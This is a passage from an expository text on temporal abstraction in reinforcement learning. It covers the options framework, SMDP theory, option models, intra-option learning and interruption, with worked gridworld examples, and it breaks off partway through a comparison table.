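# Options and unsupervised skill discovery in reinforcement learning

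## Markov decision processes and mutual information

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the usual formulation, the agent makes one decision at each time step. A robot, for example, picks a set of motor torques, observes the result, and picks again a fraction of a second later. An option is a longer course of action that the agent can choose as a single decision, such as walking to the door. Formally, it consists of a policy, a rule for where it may start, and a rule for when it stops. Designers can write options by hand, but much of the research is about agents that construct their own. In one branch of this research, unsupervised skill discovery, agents learn a set of behaviours before anyone gives them a task.

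Most of this work relies on Markov decision processes and mutual information. A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in a world over time, and mutual information measures how much knowing one uncertain quantity tells us about another.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward rule. At each time step the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The transition rule p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′, and the reward rule gives a number r for the step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any information about the past that still affects what happens next. For example, the state of a thrown ball must include its velocity as well as its position,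 because both affect where it goes next.

An agent starts in the bottom left cell of a three-by-three grid, and its goal is the top right cell. The states are the nine cells and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The move that enters the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "Pick one of the four moves at random" is a policy, and so is "go right until the wall, then up". To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the standard choice is the discounted sum

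r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a late reward count for less than an early one, and with γ below 1 it also keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever. The shortest route across the grid takes four moves, so with γ = 0.9 the reward at the end of it contributes 0.9³, or 0.729.

The value function V(s) of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows that policy. The value of the start cell is about 0.20 under the random policy and 0.729 under the best policy. Under the best policy, the two cells next to the goal have value 1, the centre has value 0.9, and the value is multiplied by 0.9 again for each additional step from the goal.

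These numbers hang together in a way that most algorithms in the field exploit. The value of a state equals the reward for the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. For the best policy this gives the Bellman equation:

V\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

At the start cell, moving right gives no immediate reward and leads to a cell with value 0.81, so the move has value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Moving into the wall has value 0.9 × 0.729, about 0.656. Moving right (or up, by symmetry) is therefore better, and anyone who knows V\* everywhere can find an optimal policy by making this comparison in each cell.

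Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the transition and reward rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar world does not have. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets round this. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state, of the discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. After every step it shifts one entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

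Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over b of Q(s′, b) ]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the bracket contains the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, according to the current table. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1. Their proof assumes bounded rewards, a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. It also assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan argued that, although this condition may look strong, no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker one.

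The guarantee concerns the limit, and is silent on how long an agent needs to get anywhere useful.

### When the reward is far away

An agent has to decide what experience to collect (the exploration problem) and work out which of its past decisions caused a result (the credit assignment problem). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning at several time scales, treats these as two of the fundamental problems of learning from interaction. Both get harder as the number of decisions between the agent and its reward increases.

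In a common exploration method, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one. But if every entry in the table starts at zero and only the goal gives a reward, all entries stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal. Until then, all actions are tied, and an agent that breaks ties at random chooses every action at random.

A random walk works well enough on the small grid. Six of the 256 sequences of four moves lead from the start to the goal, and a random walk gets there after 27 moves on average. On an eleven-by-eleven grid, the shortest route is twenty moves long, and a random sequence of twenty moves has roughly one chance in six million of following such a route. An agent that keeps moving will eventually reach the goal, but the time this takes depends on the environment. In a straight corridor with a closed end behind the agent,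 a random walk to a goal L cells away takes L(L + 1) moves on average. This is 110 moves for ten cells and 10,100 for a hundred, which is slow but tolerable. If instead every wrong move sends the agent back to the start, and half of all moves are wrong, a goal only twenty cells away takes about 2.1 million moves.

When the agent reaches the goal, Q-learning carries the reward back to earlier decisions one step at a time, because each update uses only the entry for the next state. On the three-by-three grid, with α = 0.5, the first successful episode changes only the entry for the last move, from 0 to 0.5. If the agent takes the same four-move route again, the last move rises to 0.75 and the move before it gets its first non-zero estimate, 0.225. The opening move stays at zero until the fourth episode, when it reaches 0.046, well below the correct 0.729. On the large grid, an agent that retraced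 one shortest route would need twenty episodes to get a non-zero estimate for its first move.

Some remedies leave the one-step action unchanged. Watkins and Dayan noted that an agent that remembers its experience can use each piece of it more than once, though this makes the agent depend more on the particular sample it collected. Other algorithms carry a reward back over many steps in one update. These methods make better use of a reward the agent has already found, but they do little to help it find one in the first place.

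Longer actions address both problems. Suppose the agent's four moves are replaced with four options, which take it up, down, left or right until it reaches a wall. It can then cross the grid in two decisions. If it picks options at random, it has a one in eight chance of reaching the goal with its first two choices, on both the small grid and the eleven-by-eleven one. The value of the reward also needs only two updates to propagate back to the start.

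The example favours options because the goal is in a corner. If the goal were in the middle of the large grid, an agent restricted to these four options would slide around the edge forever. Klissarov and colleagues note more generally that a decomposition poorly suited to the problem can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. They also point out that single-step actions are always enough to represent an optimal policy. Options therefore cannot raise the best achievable reward, but they can change how much experience and computation an agent needs to do reasonably well. Finding the options also takes experience and computation, so they reduce the total only if using them later saves more than finding them took.

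### Where longer actions came from

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, trace it in artificial intelligence to at least the early 1970s, mainly to STRIPS-style planning programs, which search for a sequence of symbolic operations that turns a starting situation into a desired one. Such a planner can store a useful sequence as a macro-operator and then treat it as one operation. But a classical macro-operator is a fixed list, so it can't adapt when chance makes a step fail, such as when a robot's hand slips off a door handle.

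Conventional MDPs handle chance well but, as Sutton and colleagues observed, do not represent a course of action that persists for a variable time. What the agent does at time t affects the state and reward at t + 1, and then it chooses again. During the 1990s several groups, including Bradtke and Duff, Mahadevan and colleagues, and Parr, adopted semi-Markov decision processes, in which one action may last for many steps but is treated as indivisible. Sutton and colleagues instead described each long action as a policy in the underlying MDP that an agent can inspect, alter and learn. They chose the word "option" partly to avoid existing terms such as "macro-actions", "behaviors" and "subcontrollers".

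### Entropy and mutual information

Everything so far assumes a reward. To learn skills without one, an agent needs another quantity to maximise. A popular choice comes from information theory, which Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* to analyse how messages are sent from one point to another.

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its outcome is:

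H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. A fair die, with six equally likely faces, has about 2.58 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once somebody has observed Y. Mutual information is the difference that the observation makes:

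I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

As an example of how this applies to skills, suppose a fair coin sets a label z to 0 or 1, and the agent receives the label before it moves. The agent walks a few steps and stops on the left or right side of a room. An observer sees where it stopped and tries to infer the label. Before looking, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty. If the agent always goes left on 0 and right on 1, no uncertainty remains after looking, so the mutual information between the label and the stopping side is 1 bit. If the agent goes to the correct side only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. It falls to about 0.19 bits at 75%, and to zero if the agent ignores the label.

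Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number has a second reading, with S for the stopping place:

I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

The score, H(S) − H(S | Z), is high only when the agent ends up in varied places overall and its stopping place is predictable from the label. An agent that picks a side at random, whatever its label, has H(S) = 1 and H(S | Z) = 1, so its score is zero. An agent that always goes left also scores zero, because H(S) is zero.

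Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the label, so two labels yield at most 1 bit, and 3 bits require at least eight labels whose outcomes an observer can tell apart. It also depends only on probabilities, not on the distance between outcomes or their usefulness. An agent whose two labels lead reliably to two neighbouring floor tiles therefore scores the same 1 bit as an agent whose labels lead to opposite ends of a building.

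These expressions contain no task reward, and an agent can estimate them from its own experience. Researchers have therefore used mutual information as an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Empowerment, a closely related quantity, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state.

### Open questions

Klissarov and colleagues write that it remains unclear what makes one way of dividing behaviour into longer pieces better than another, or which problems benefit from such division. This uncertainty is relevant to how an agent can find options from a task reward, the layout of its environment or mutual information alone, and to which behaviours each method tends to find or miss.

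Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people can follow a robot's behaviour more easily as steps such as "reach the stairs" than as forces at its joints, though they grant that not every method produces behaviour people can interpret. Evidence that a set of learned skills speeds up learning does not show that it makes an agent easier to predict, steer or keep within limits.

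## What an option is

Sutton and colleagues define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The option policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each primitive action while the option is running. A primitive action is one that lasts exactly one time step.
- The termination function β(s) gives the probability that the option stops when it reaches state s.

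One example is an option called open-the-door. Its initiation set contains the states in which a door is present. The agent follows the option's policy π to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination function β detects when the door is open. An agent that chooses this option draws an action from π and observes the next state s′. The option then stops with probability β(s′). Otherwise, the agent draws another action from π and the process repeats. Once the option stops, the agent chooses again and might pick an option for walking through the doorway.

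Because each action depends on the current state, the agent can reach for the knob again if the hand slips, which a fixed list of movements would not allow. The initiation set and termination function also limit the states the policy has to cover. For example, an option for docking a robot with its charger might have a policy defined only for states where the charger is visible, with β set to 1 wherever the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

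The triple contains no goal, although people naturally describe an option such as open-the-door by its purpose. Two options with the same three parts are the same option, whatever their designers intended. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) argue that describing options by their purpose causes confusion, because an option is the solution to a subtask and not the subtask itself. They propose a "partial option", which replaces the policy with a set of permitted actions and a reward for ending in desirable states. The agent then learns the policy while it learns the overall task. Klissarov and colleagues note that many methods for discovering options likewise give each option its own objective, even though the definition does not require one.

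### Primitive actions, timeouts and memory

A primitive action is an option. "Move left" has an initiation set containing every state in which moving left is possible, a policy that always picks left, and a termination function equal to 1 everywhere. An agent can therefore choose from a single list containing both "move left" and "go to the kitchen".

A termination function that depends only on the current state cannot implement a timeout. If the door is jammed, the state is the same after every failed push, and β is 0 in that state, the agent pushes forever. To give up after exactly twenty steps, the option must count its steps, and that count is not part of the state. Sutton and colleagues therefore distinguish Markov options, whose policy and termination function use only the current state, from semi-Markov options, which may use everything that has happened since the option started.

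Klissarov and colleagues mention that an option's duration can be limited without a counter by stopping the option with the same small probability at every step. With a probability of 1/20, the option lasts twenty steps on average, but its duration varies widely. It stops within five steps about 23% of the time and runs for more than forty about 13% of the time.

Running two options in sequence produces a new, longer option, which is usually semi-Markov because the agent has to remember which of the two it is running. Chaining primitive actions this way gives a fixed sequence of actions, the classical macro-action.

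An agent with several options also needs a policy over options, μ(o | s), which gives the probability of choosing each available option in each state. Together, μ and the options determine what the agent does at every time step. Sutton and colleagues call this behaviour the flat policy, and point out that it is usually not Markov, even if μ and all the options are. For example, an agent in a room with one door to the east and one to the south may pass through the same cell on its way to either door. In that cell it moves right if it is heading for the east door and down if it is heading for the south door, so predicting its next move requires knowing which option is running as well as which cell it is in.

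### Related formalisms

Researchers have described long actions in several other ways. The table compares them by the three parts of an option.

| | Where it may start | How it picks actions | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed macro-action | Where its first action is available | Follows a fixed list, whatever happens | At the end of the list |
| Hierarchy of abstract machines | Where the program calls it | Follows a partly written program; the agent learns the rest | When the program returns |
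| MAXQ subtask | Where the subtask is unfinished | Learned policy | When the state passes the designer's test for completion |
| Feudal subgoal | Wherever a higher level sets it | Learned policy, rewarded for reaching the subgoal | When the higher level takes over again |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Usually anywhere | One learned policy that takes the goal as an input | By a rule attached to the goal, often on arrival |
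| Label-conditioned skill | Usually anywhere | One learned policy that takes a label z as an input | Usually after a fixed number of steps |

Some of these formalisms also have features that options lack. In Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, a designer writes a program that leaves some choices for the agent to learn. The program might require the agent to carry an object to a door after picking it up, but let it learn which object to pick up. Klissarov and colleagues explain that such a program restricts the order in which the agent can use its behaviours, whereas a set of options allows any order that the initiation sets permit. The best policy the agent can learn is therefore the best one consistent with the program.

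Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ starts from a hierarchy of subtasks supplied by a designer. It splits the value of choosing a subtask into the reward from the subtask and the reward from completing the parent task afterwards. A subtask such as navigating to a location can then ignore any part of the state that does not affect navigation. In the experiments in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, such simplifications let the agent converge much faster than ordinary Q-learning. It converged to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask is solved as well as its own subtasks allow. Such a policy can still be poor overall. If the subtask is to leave a room quickly, for example, the agent learns to use the nearest door even when another is closer to its destination.

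Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced feudal reinforcement learning, in which a higher level called a manager sets subgoals and rewards a lower level for reaching them. The manager receives only a simplified version of the state. Goal-conditioned policies also use subgoals, with one learned function for all goals so that practice on one can improve performance on others.

Unsupervised skill discovery usually produces label-conditioned skills. The designer typically lets every skill start anywhere and run for a fixed time, so the agent learns only the policy, not the initiation set or the termination condition. Unlike a goal, the label need not describe an outcome, so someone may have to run skill 7 to find out that it is a backflip.

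### Why an MDP with options is an SMDP

A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision process in which an action can last for many steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the expected discounted reward for each action in each state, and the joint distribution of the next state and the time it takes to get there. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP, provided that the agent chooses only among those options and runs each until it terminates.

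In the proof, the states are those of the MDP and the actions are the options. Once the agent starts an option in a given state, the option's policy, its termination function and the MDP's transition rule determine the probability of everything that can happen until the option stops. They therefore determine the expected reward and the probability that the option ends in each state after each number of steps. Events before the option started make no difference, because the MDP is Markov and a semi-Markov option can depend only on what has happened since it began. The theorem would fail for an option that depended on the agent's actions before it started, unless the state recorded them.

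Because of this theorem, established methods for planning and learning in SMDPs apply to options without modification, provided the set of options is fixed. If the agent is still learning an option's policy, the consequences of choosing that option in a given state can change over time. The agent also needs at least one available option in every state where another can end. Running each option to termination is called call-and-return execution. An agent may instead interrupt an option, which in effect changes the option's termination function.

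### Option models and option values

To plan with options, an agent has to predict what they do. An option model contains a reward part and an arrival part:

r(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

w(s′ | s, o) = Σ over k of γᵏ × Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps)

The reward part is the discounted reward that the agent expects to collect while the option runs, where k is the number of steps it lasts. The arrival part is a weight for each state in which the option might stop. The weight is large if the option is likely to stop there and does so soon. Since the weights already include the discount, the Bellman equation over options has no separate γ:

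V\*(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ w(s′ | s, o) V\*(s′) ]

Here V\*(s) is the best value the agent can achieve with its options. For a primitive action, w is γ times the transition probability, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

As an example, suppose that γ is 0.9, every step has a reward of −1, and an option always ends in a state worth 10. It takes three steps with probability 0.8 and five steps with probability 0.2. Its arrival weight is

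0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.701

Three steps have a discounted reward of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, and five steps have about −4.10. The reward part is therefore

0.8 × (−2.71) + 0.2 × (−4.10) ≈ −2.99

The option's value is −2.99 + 0.701 × 10, or about 4.03. If another option reached the same state in exactly four steps, its value would be about 3.12, so the agent should prefer the first option, whose duration is less predictable. The agent can compare the two without simulating the steps in between.

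*Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 1998) shows how to combine such models. To predict the result of running option a and then option b, the agent multiplies their arrival weights to get the combined weight. It then multiplies b's reward by a's arrival weight and adds the result to a's reward. If the agent could run the option above twice in a row, with the same timing and rewards both times, the arrival weight would be 0.701², or about 0.49, and the reward part would be −2.99 + 0.701 × (−2.99), or about −5.08. When an option can end in several states, the same calculation sums over all of them. An agent can therefore predict the result of a long plan from the models of the options in it.

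Precup and colleagues also prove that the Bellman equation over options has a unique solution, and that value iteration finds it. Value iteration starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of the equation. The proof relies on each sweep through the states shrinking the errors. In the example, an error of 1 in the value of the final state becomes an error of 0.701 in the value of the option, compared with 0.9 for a single primitive action. Longer options shrink errors more, but the guarantee for a whole set of options depends on the shortest ones. If the set includes primitive actions, errors are only guaranteed to shrink by a factor of 0.9 per sweep.

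An agent can also learn option values without a model. SMDP Q-learning makes one update each time an option stops:

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max over o′ of Q(s′, o′) ]

Here r is the discounted reward collected along the way and k is the number of steps. In the example, the bracket equals 4.58 when the option takes three steps and about 1.81 when it takes five. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 4.03, the value calculated from the model. Under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning, the estimates converge to the best values achievable with the given options, which may be lower than the best values in the MDP. Jong and colleagues note that a single update per option is too slow in practice, so most implementations also learn from the intermediate steps.

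### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options on a grid divided into four rooms, with a hallway cell connecting each neighbouring pair. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent moves in one of the other three directions. Each room has two hallway options, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in the room to a different exit. The experimenters supplied each option's policy and an accurate model of the option. They used a discount factor of 0.9 and started value iteration with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

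When the goal was one of the hallways, planning with primitive actions extended the region of accurate values by one cell per sweep. With the hallway options alone, the first sweep produced accurate values for every state in the two rooms next to the goal, and the second for the rest of the grid, which gave the agent a complete and optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation, because each cell had two hallway options with two possible end states each, instead of four actions with four possible next states each.

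Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that this was a particularly favourable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never solve the task, because all of them end in hallways. With both hallway options and primitive actions, accurate values again spread one cell at a time for the first two sweeps, until they reached a hallway. From the third sweep onwards, they spread room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere, whereas with primitive actions alone only the states within three steps of the goal would have had non-zero values.

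The results for SMDP Q-learning were similar. The agent started each episode in the top left corner and chose at random 10% of the time. It reached both goals much faster with hallway options than without, even in the first episode. But when the goal was inside a room, an agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run. It could only travel between hallways, so it reached the goal only by chance, when a move went wrong.

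Hallway options suit a world made of rooms, which may explain the gains. Precup and colleagues also tried an empty grid with options that led to four randomly chosen cells. Adding these options to the primitive actions still made value iteration converge faster, averaged over every possible goal position. This suggests that options can speed up planning without matching the environment's layout. However, the agent had learned the options and their models in an earlier random walk, and the comparison excluded that learning.

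### When options do not help

Precup and colleagues prove that starting with any option and then acting optimally can't be worth more than acting optimally from the beginning. If options replace the primitive actions, the best achievable value can fall. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks and opens only with an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that can open doors only with a standard skill may never get through.

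*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) bounds this loss for one way of constructing options. The method divides the states into regions, such as rooms, and solves each region as a small separate problem, using an estimate of how valuable each exit is. The resulting policy runs until the agent leaves the region. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, an agent that uses only these policies loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 18. If every option lasts at least five steps, the bound falls to about 2.9, because the agent makes fewer decisions that an error could affect. However, it is hard to estimate the exits' values well before solving the problem. A simpler approach is to write one option for each exit, but an agent that slips towards another exit will then try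 to get back to the one it chose, even if both are equally good.

Keeping the primitive actions avoids this loss but can make planning slower. Hauskrecht and colleagues report that if value iteration starts with values at or above the true ones, adding macro-actions never reduces the number of sweeps it needs. The values then have to come down, but each update takes the maximum over the available choices, and adding a choice can't lower a maximum. The values with macro-actions are therefore never closer to the true values than those without them. The four-rooms experiment avoided this problem because its values started at or below the true ones, but optimistic starting values are common in reinforcement learning because they encourage an agent to try things it knows little about. Adding macro-actions also makes each sweep take longer. On a maze with 121 states and eleven rooms, a sweep took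 0.045 seconds with primitive actions alone and 0.12 seconds with both kinds.

The evidence that options speed up learning is also weaker than it looks. In many experiments, an agent constructs options partway through training by replaying its stored experience, and then learns faster than an agent that uses plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues tested how much of this improvement came from replay. In their version of the four-rooms grid, one agent received the doorways as subgoals after twenty episodes and used replay to learn options for reaching them. Another agent used the same number of replay updates to improve its ordinary action values, without creating options. Over fifty runs, the two improved by the same amount. This is a single small task, but it shows that a comparison with plain Q-learning can't isolate the effect of options.

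In another experiment, Jong and colleagues gave the agent the correct doorway subgoals from the start and let it learn the option policies alongside the main task. This agent did substantially worse than plain Q-learning. They attribute this mainly to poor early exploration, not to the options changing as they were learned.

An extra option can disrupt exploration. In the corridor with a closed end, a random walk takes 110 moves on average to reach a goal ten cells away. Suppose the agent also has an option that returns it to the start, and it picks at random among left, right and this option. It then needs 32,835 decisions on average, nearly three hundred times as many, and some of those decisions take several steps. The same option would be very useful if the next task were to get back to the start.

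*Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) studies these trade-offs through regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. It analyses a version of UCRL, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. If the options exclude the best policy, the regret includes a term equal to the elapsed time multiplied by the gap in average reward between the best policy and the best one the options allow. If that gap is 2% of the best average reward, the agent keeps losing 2% however much it learns. Such options can still be worthwhile if they make early learning much faster and the agent doesn't run for too long.

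If the options allow an optimal policy, they can reduce the regret bound under certain conditions. Fruit and Lazaric assume that there are no more options than primitive actions and that every option has a maximum duration. The options must also last long enough to reduce the number of decisions, without making it much harder to get from one state to another. Their example is a square grid in which each option moves the agent in one direction and, except near walls, is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to m. As m increased, the measured regret first fell below that of learning with primitive actions, then rose and eventually exceeded it. The best m grows roughly as the square root of the grid's width.

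Options that always moved exactly m steps did much worse in the analysis, even though Fruit and Lazaric argue that they still permit optimal performance. An agent that can only jump five cells at a time may have no direct way to reach the next cell, which slows exploration. No value of m satisfied the condition for an improvement.

These results compare upper bounds on regret, so they do not establish what happens in every environment. The favourable bound also excludes options that can visit the same state twice before they stop, because such options have no maximum duration. The hallway options in the four-rooms grid can do this, since a failed move can send the agent back to a cell it has just left. For these options, the bound eventually becomes worse than the one for primitive actions. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this reflects a weakness of options or only a limitation of their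 proof.

Even a good set of options takes time to construct, and faster planning has to make up for that time. Hauskrecht and colleagues measured this on three mazes by repeatedly moving the goal and planning again, reusing the macro-actions in unchanged rooms and using primitive actions in the changed room. On the largest maze, preparing the macro-actions took 24.47 seconds and reduced the average planning time from 5.94 to 4.89 seconds per task, so it saved time overall only after 24 tasks. The two smaller mazes required 22 and 23 tasks. The plans were also somewhat worse, with an average cost of 10.72 on the largest maze compared with 9.96 for planning with primitive actions alone.

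How much options help also depends on the environment. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) analyse deterministic environments with sparse rewards and a finite number of actions. They find that skills improve performance less when solutions are harder to compress. For example, a route such as "ten steps right, then ten steps up" can be described briefly using longer moves, whereas a randomly chosen lock combination has no repeated pieces for an option to capture.

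## Committing to an option and interrupting it

SMDP methods treat an option as an indivisible unit and learn from it only when it stops. But the agent sees every state it passes through and can work out which action each of its other options would have chosen there. The agent can therefore learn about several options from a single step, and interrupt an option when another becomes more valuable.

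### Learning about many options from one step

Suppose an option runs for ten steps. SMDP Q-learning makes one update, for the state where the option started. Sutton and colleagues point out that a Markov option could have started in any of the nine states in between, since its behaviour depends only on the current state. The same ten steps also carry information about other options that would have chosen the same actions but stopped elsewhere.

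To use this information, the agent needs a value for arriving in state s′ while option o is running. With probability β(s′) the option stops there and the agent picks the best option available. Otherwise the option continues:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max over o′ of Q(s′, o′)

The value of o in the previous state is the expected reward for one step plus γ times this quantity. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent can turn that relation into an update:

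Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ U(s′, o) ]

The update is valid for any option that would have chosen the action the agent took, whether or not that option was running. Intra-option Q-learning applies it to all such options after every step.

For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 is heading for the east door of a room. It moves right, receives a reward of −1 and arrives in s′, where its highest estimate for any option is 6. The east-door option continues in s′ and has an estimate of 5 there, so its bracket is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. An option that walks right until it meets a wall also continues, with an estimate of 3, so its bracket is 1.7. The primitive action "right" always stops after one step, so its bracket uses the highest estimate and equals 4.4. An option for reaching the south door would have moved down, so the agent does not update its value. The agent has updated three estimates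 after one step, while SMDP Q-learning would not have updated any yet.

Sutton and colleagues prove that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the best values achievable with the given options, whichever options the agent runs while learning. The result requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, and the options to be Markov with deterministic policies. The proof relies on U being a weighted average of two estimates from the table, which makes the expected error in the bracket at most γ times the largest error in the table, so the errors shrink.

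If an option's policy is deterministic, the agent can check whether the option would have chosen a given action. But if an option moves right half the time, a single move to the right doesn't show whether the agent was behaving as the option would. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues left the extension to such options for future research. Options with memory are even harder to handle, since an option that terminates after exactly twenty steps may have to run to the end before the agent can evaluate it.

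Sutton, Precup and Singh tested intra-option learning on the four-rooms grid in *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, an earlier draft of this work. In one experiment, the agent chose only primitive actions, at random, and never ran a hallway option, so SMDP Q-learning would have learned nothing about the hallway options. The intra-option estimates still approached the correct values. In another experiment, the agent could choose both hallway options and primitive actions. Over 10,000 episodes and thirty repetitions, the error in the hallway options' values fell significantly faster with intra-option learning than with SMDP Q-learning. It also fell faster than with macro Q-learning, which updates the primitive actions taken along the way as well as the option itself.

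Option models can be learned in the same way. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of the reward part, r(s, o), towards

r + γ (1 − β(s′)) r(s′, o)

and makes a matching update to the arrival weights. In the 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues compared this with averaging the outcomes of completed options, while an agent chose at random among hallway options and primitive actions. The intra-option method again learned significantly faster, even though sample averages should give the SMDP method its best performance. These experiments used one small grid and eight hand-written options. They measured how much experience the agent needed and not how much computation, which grows with the number of options it updates at each step.

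### When switching is worth more than continuing

While an option is running, an agent that has option values can compare Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option until it ends, with V(s), the value of choosing again, at each step. If V(s) is higher, the agent can stop the option and choose again.

Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting options in states where continuing is worth less than choosing again never lowers the value of any state. The theorem holds for any Markov policy over options. Only the options' termination functions change, so that the options also stop in some or all of those states. Value strictly increases in any state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

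The proof starts with an agent that applies the new rule to one option and then goes back to running every option to the end. Nothing changes unless the agent interrupts that option, in which case it gets V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o), so using the rule once can't lower value. If the agent applies the rule to two options in a row, the second use can't lower the value from the point where the first option ended, for the same reason. The argument extends to any number of options and, in the limit, to an agent that always uses the rule.

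The comparison must use the true values of the original policy, so an agent with poor estimates may abandon a good option by mistake. The theorem also covers only switches that are better according to the agent's own values, so it may not apply when an operator stops the agent.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain from interrupting options with a navigation task on a continuous plane. The agent moves 0.01 units per step in any direction and tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It has seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark and stops on arrival. An option is available only within a circle around its landmark. One landmark coincides with the goal, so the agent can get there by travelling from landmark to landmark. The best such route takes 600 steps. If the agent uses the same values but switches whenever another landmark becomes a better target, it takes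 a shorter path and arrives in 474 steps. The best possible path takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 excess steps. The agent still can't match the best path, because every move has to head for one of the landmarks.

In a second task, the agent pushes a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1. The other brings it to rest at position 2, but is available only beyond position 0.5. If the agent runs the first option to the end, it must slow the mass almost to a standstill at position 1 and then accelerate it again, so the task takes over 200 steps. If the agent can interrupt the first option, it can switch to the second while the mass is still moving, and the task takes only 121 steps.

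These improvements require little extra computation, because the agent has already calculated the values and only has to compare them at each step. In the extreme case, it chooses again at every step and always takes the option with the highest value. It may then never follow an option for more than one step, but the options are still useful because they can make the values much quicker to find.

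### Losses from execution and losses from training

In the landmark task, the agent planned its route as if it had to reach every landmark, and cut corners only when it carried out the plan. It might have chosen a different route if it had planned with the shortcuts in mind. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, call the loss from running options to the end *execution suboptimality*, and the loss from training as if they will always run to the end *policy suboptimality*. They argue that Sutton and colleagues identified the first but overlooked the second.

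One example is a gridworld in which a ring of corridors surrounds a block of obstacles. The agent starts on the bottom edge and has to reach the top left corner, receiving a reward of −1 per step. The route takes 12 steps through the left corridor and 14 through the right. A higher-level policy picks subgoals exactly five cells away, and a lower-level policy walks to each subgoal by the shortest path.

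When the agent enters the bottom left corner, it has a 50% chance of jumping two cells up the left corridor. When it enters the bottom right corner, it has a 50% chance of jumping to the top of the right corridor, five steps from the goal.

A committed agent runs each subgoal to completion, and a step-by-step agent picks a new subgoal at every step. The expected return depends on which of these the higher-level policy was trained for and which the agent uses when it acts:

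| | Acts with commitment | Acts step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for commitment | −12 | −11 |
| Trained for step-by-step execution | −14 | −8 |

- **−12:** The agent goes left. Its first subgoal is one cell above the corner, so if it jumps two cells it overshoots and has to walk back. It takes 12 steps whether or not it jumps.
- **−11:** The agent uses the same policy but picks a new subgoal after the jump and keeps going up. It takes 10 steps with the jump and 12 without, or 11 on average.
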